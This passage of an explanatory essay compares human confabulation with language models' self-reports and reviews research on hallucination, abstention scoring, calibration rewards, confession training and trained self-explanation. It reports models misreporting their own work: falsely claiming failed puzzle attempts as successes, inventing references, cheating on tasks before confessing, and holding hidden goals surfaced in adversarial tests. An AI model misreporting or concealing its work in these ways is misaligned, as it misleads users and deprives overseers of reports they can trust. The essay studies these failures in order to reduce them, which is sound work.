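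Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the models. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of parts were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. We would expect this if an accurate report draws on the same information as the choice. But the accurate reporters all came from the later stage of training and the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the test may partly detect something else that changed in between. The reports were also about a character's preferences, which may differ from a model's reasons for an ordinary answer.

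A model's reports about its internal states deserve the least trust, especially when they concern feelings. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9 during conversations, then compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Steering a model along the probes' directions changed its behaviour in the expected way, though the probes don't show that a model feels anything.

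Over ten turns, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused on average, while the probe readings moved in the opposite direction. Even where a rating and a probe were clearly related, the probe's reading explained only 2% of the variation in ratings when taken before the question, and about 14% when taken after it.

Asking a question shifted the readings a long way, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them as much as one about happiness. A rating therefore reflects the model's state after the question more than the state the user wanted to know about. The ratings also weren't specific, since a rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 27 billion weights.

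### Why fluency and detail are poor evidence

A detailed account is often more convincing than a vague one. Detail in a person's memory is at least some evidence that the event happened, but detail in an explanation is much weaker evidence that the reasons given are the real ones. Johansson and colleagues had raters compare the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for choices they had never made. The raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the reasons were.

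Detail is even less informative in a model's self-report. A model learns from text full of people describing their thoughts and feelings, so it can describe an inner state in detail whether or not it has access to one. When Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", but the experiment could not show whether that was true.

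A model's more fluent reports can even be the less accurate ones. Haiku's account of its sum was clear, complete and false, while an accurate account would have sounded strange. Qwen's wrong answer, "apple", came sooner than its correct answers. The inaccurate reporters that Atkinson and colleagues studied usually gave a precise number for every attribute, in the same format as the accurate ones.

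## What does the comparison imply for honesty training?

A false self-report can look exactly like a true one, so developers can't make a model honest just by teaching it to sound candid. They have at least four abilities to train, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a user asks for a paper by an obscure researcher, and the model knows of none:

| Ability | How the model fails without it |
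|---|---|
| Detecting that it doesn't know | Nothing in its activations separates this question from one it can answer |
| Acting on that signal | The signal is there, but the model invents a title anyway |
| Tracking sources | It treats a title it has just composed as one from its training data |
| Reporting truthfully | It has registered that it made up the title, but tells the user the paper is real |

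A confabulating patient may fail to detect an error, act on a doubt or track where a memory came from, but she says what she believes. A model that resembles her therefore needs a different remedy from one that lies.

### Why a penalty for deception is not enough

A penalty for deception applies when a model's statement contradicts what it believes, so it would not apply to a sincere speaker like the woman in Bern. If a model gives 40 false answers and recognizes the error in only five, even a perfect penalty would remove just those five, because the model believes the other 35.

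In theory, the penalty could even do harm by discouraging checking as well as lying. A model that checks its answers and hides the failures would lose points, while a model that never checks would not, because it would have found no failures to hide.

A penalty for all false answers also covers errors the model hasn't detected. But someone has to know the right answers, and the size of the penalty matters.

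### Scoring that makes it worth admitting ignorance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess is worth making. Nine of the ten influential tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper also describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave dates in July, June and January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

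The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Let *t* be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. If the test counted only right answers, the same guess would earn an average of 0.6 points, so the model should guess.

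The calculation assumes that the model has a good estimate of its chance of being right. Take the two models from the earlier calibration example, which both get 60 of 100 questions right. With a penalty of 3, they would score:

| | 60% sure of every answer | 90% sure of 60 answers, 15% sure of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Score if it answers everything | −60 | −60 |
| Score if it answers only when more than 75% sure | 0 | 36 |
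| Right answers it withholds | 60 | 6 |

The model that is equally sure of everything can avoid the penalty only by staying silent, while the other can choose which questions to answer. The scoring therefore rewards better detection as well as more caution, but it doesn't provide a way to improve detection.

Pretraining alone won't produce this restraint. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that, under simplified conditions, a newly pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts the text leaves out. OpenAI's summary of the paper adds that fabrications are still not inevitable, because a model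 can decline to answer.

References don't fit this explanation well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models often invent references, even though most publications are mentioned many times on web pages and in other papers. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

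Kalai and colleagues also tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
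|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With the check, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones, a trade most users would probably accept. But every model would rank lower on accuracy with the check, so a developer who cares about rankings has a reason to leave it out. If each wrong answer loses one point, all four models score higher with the check.

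The check lets a model act on disagreement between its answers. It doesn't train the model, and like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats.

Telling the models about the scoring helped only partly. They declined more often when the stakes were higher, but without the check, all four scored below zero when the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question. We can't tell from the scores whether the models misjudged their chances or judged them well and guessed anyway. Real users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model has to infer the stakes.

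### Refusals built from a model's own errors

According to Kazei, Meta tried to teach its Llama 3 models to decline by finding questions they answered confidently but wrongly, then generating refusals to those questions as training examples.

It matters that the errors were the model's own, because examples from a person who didn't know the capital of Mongolia might teach the model to decline a question it could have answered. The model would also get no warning about questions the person got right and it got wrong.

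This training could improve monitoring, or it could just teach the model to refuse more often. Kazei found some evidence that fits better monitoring. A model's activations predicted whether its answers would be correct much more accurately in Llama 3.2 3B than in the small Qwen and Gemma models, whose published reports describe no similar training. A probe trained on one set of Llama's answers kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was applied to another set. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals, so the probe wasn't just detecting that the model was about to refuse. A larger Qwen model did little better than the small one, so size is an unlikely explanation.

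But the three companies' models differ in many other ways, and only a comparison of Llama before and after this stage could show what the training did. To count the correct answers lost, developers need to test the model on questions it used to answer correctly and see how many it now declines. A count of all refusals wouldn't be enough, since steering can make a model refuse questions about people that it would otherwise answer correctly.

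### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model that declines gives the user nothing, even if it had a 70% chance of being right. Developers can instead have it answer and state its confidence, then penalise the gap between that confidence and the outcome. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common penalty, the Brier score, is (*q* − *c*)². If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, then:

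expected penalty = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.33 for 90%.

The second part of the formula, *p*(1 − *p*), rewards a model for distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Both models in the calibration example are perfectly calibrated, but the one that gives every answer 60% confidence has an average penalty of 0.24, while the other averages 0.105.

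A model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A reward of *c* − (*q* − *c*)² prevents this, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the probability that its answer is correct, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

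This method lets a model give all its right answers, though a user may ignore one that comes with low confidence. But a model could reduce its penalty without better monitoring, by learning that it is usually right about capital cities and usually wrong about minor athletes, and reporting those averages as its confidence. Its percentages would improve, but they wouldn't show which of its answers about athletes were wrong. Developers can check for this by measuring whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a single subject. Answers can also become more accurate without confidence becoming more reliable. In the word-pair tests, feedback helped Llama 3.3 identify sources, but the model still tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

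### Confessions

OpenAI has trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating. The models rarely failed to report their misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests.

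A confession makes it easier for a model to report truthfully. Writing one might also help the model detect errors, since it can reread its answer. But a model can only confess to what it detects. If it has invented a reference and nothing in its activations marks the reference as doubtful, "I believe this reference is real" is an honest confession that doesn't help the user.

A related method suggests that such training mainly affects willingness to report. *Split Personality Training* reports that models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. The models can't have learned what those goals were from the factual questions, so the training probably made them more willing to report something they already registered.

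Confessions don't directly reduce the number of right answers, because they leave the main answer unchanged. But *Split Personality Training* warns that training a model to confess could in theory make it worse at its tasks, since the same weights produce both the answer and the confession. The paper's method puts the honest reporting in a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the model answers.

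Models can also become less likely to admit failure if later training doesn't reward it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small Qwen model that already reported failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it further in 20 separate runs, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. In another test, ten training runs continued from the same halfway point with different random draws, and the resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

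Detecting a failure and admitting it were separate steps. The models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun an admission. When Feng and colleagues inserted a paragraph break there, like the one in the reports the models had learned from, admissions became more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong didn't make admissions more consistent. On a different puzzle, the problem was the checking itself, which the models rarely did properly until their training included examples of it.

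Rewarding admissions directly can bring them back, but only while the model still sometimes produces one, because training can't reward something that never happens. Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation in how often the small models admitted failure, but they solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model, the share of failures falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show such large differences, so the instability isn't universal.

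### Explanations checked against experiments

If people reward explanations that sound right, a model may learn to write plausible ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead rewarded explanations that matched the results of experiments. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

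| Who made the prediction | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the same task | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen reported that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint changed its answer in about half of them. Llama, trained on the same examples, shows how much an outsider could learn from them, so Qwen's lead of 25 percentage points is evidence of privileged access.

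This access may come from similarity between the models rather than from anything like introspection. In another task, models had to describe what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represented. The older Llama 3 8B did this as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. In the hint task, the trained copy could also have worked out how it would answer without the hint, which requires no record of how the hint affected the original answer.

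The training improves the accuracy of the reports and not just their wording, because an experiment determines which report is right. It doesn't make the model decline any questions, but it requires thousands of measured examples. The trained copy describes the original model, whose weights don't change, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't explaining itself in the strictest sense.

The same approach might help models track sources. Researchers could remove a document from the context, see whether the answer changes, and train the model to say whether it relied on the document. This would complement existing partial remedies, such as training on documents with identifiers and using agents' logs to give them a list of actions that failed.

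### Feedback for patients who confabulate

Triviño and colleagues tested whether feedback could help people who sincerely believe their false memories. They assigned ten confabulating patients to nine treatment sessions over three weeks and ten to a waiting list for the same period. In each session, patients learned 12 items, such as words, news stories and photographs from their own lives, and recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. They also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and whether it came from the therapist or from themselves.

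After each recall, the therapist went through every error and showed the original material again, which left no room for argument. The therapist also told patients to think before answering and that "not answering is better than guessing". To measure the effect, the researchers used new material and gave no feedback:

| Average per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting list: before | Waiting list: after |
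|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Source errors | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The treated patients gave more right answers and expressed little certainty in the few confabulations that remained. They left about as many questions unanswered as before, so they didn't improve by staying silent.

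The improvement also carried over to daily life. Before treatment, all ten patients acted on their confabulations, nine of them every day. Afterwards, nine had stopped and one acted on them only occasionally, while everyone on the waiting list still did so daily. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision. Five patients on the waiting list later had the treatment and improved too.

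The trial was small, and the patients on the waiting list received no comparable attention from a therapist. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the researchers registered the trial only after they had the results. The evidence that the benefits last comes from five patients, only two of whom were followed for nine months or more.

The trial shows that training can reduce sincere errors, so developers needn't assume that a model is lying before they try to correct it. It also offers a good way to test honesty training, which is to use new material, give no feedback during the test, and count right answers and refusals as well as errors.

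It gives much less reason to expect the treatment to work the same way on a model. The patients' general memory problems persisted, and Triviño and colleagues suggest that the patients could still check their memories but had not been doing so. The closest parallel is a model that doesn't use a warning in its activations, as when the Bielik models described athletes even though their activations marked the names as unfamiliar. Feedback might teach such a model to act on the warning, but a model without one may learn only to avoid certain subjects.

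The rise in right answers is even less likely to carry over to language models. The patients had studied the material minutes earlier, so searching their memory more carefully could bring it back. A model that never learned who wrote a paper can't find the name by searching more carefully. It has to look the paper up or say that it doesn't know.
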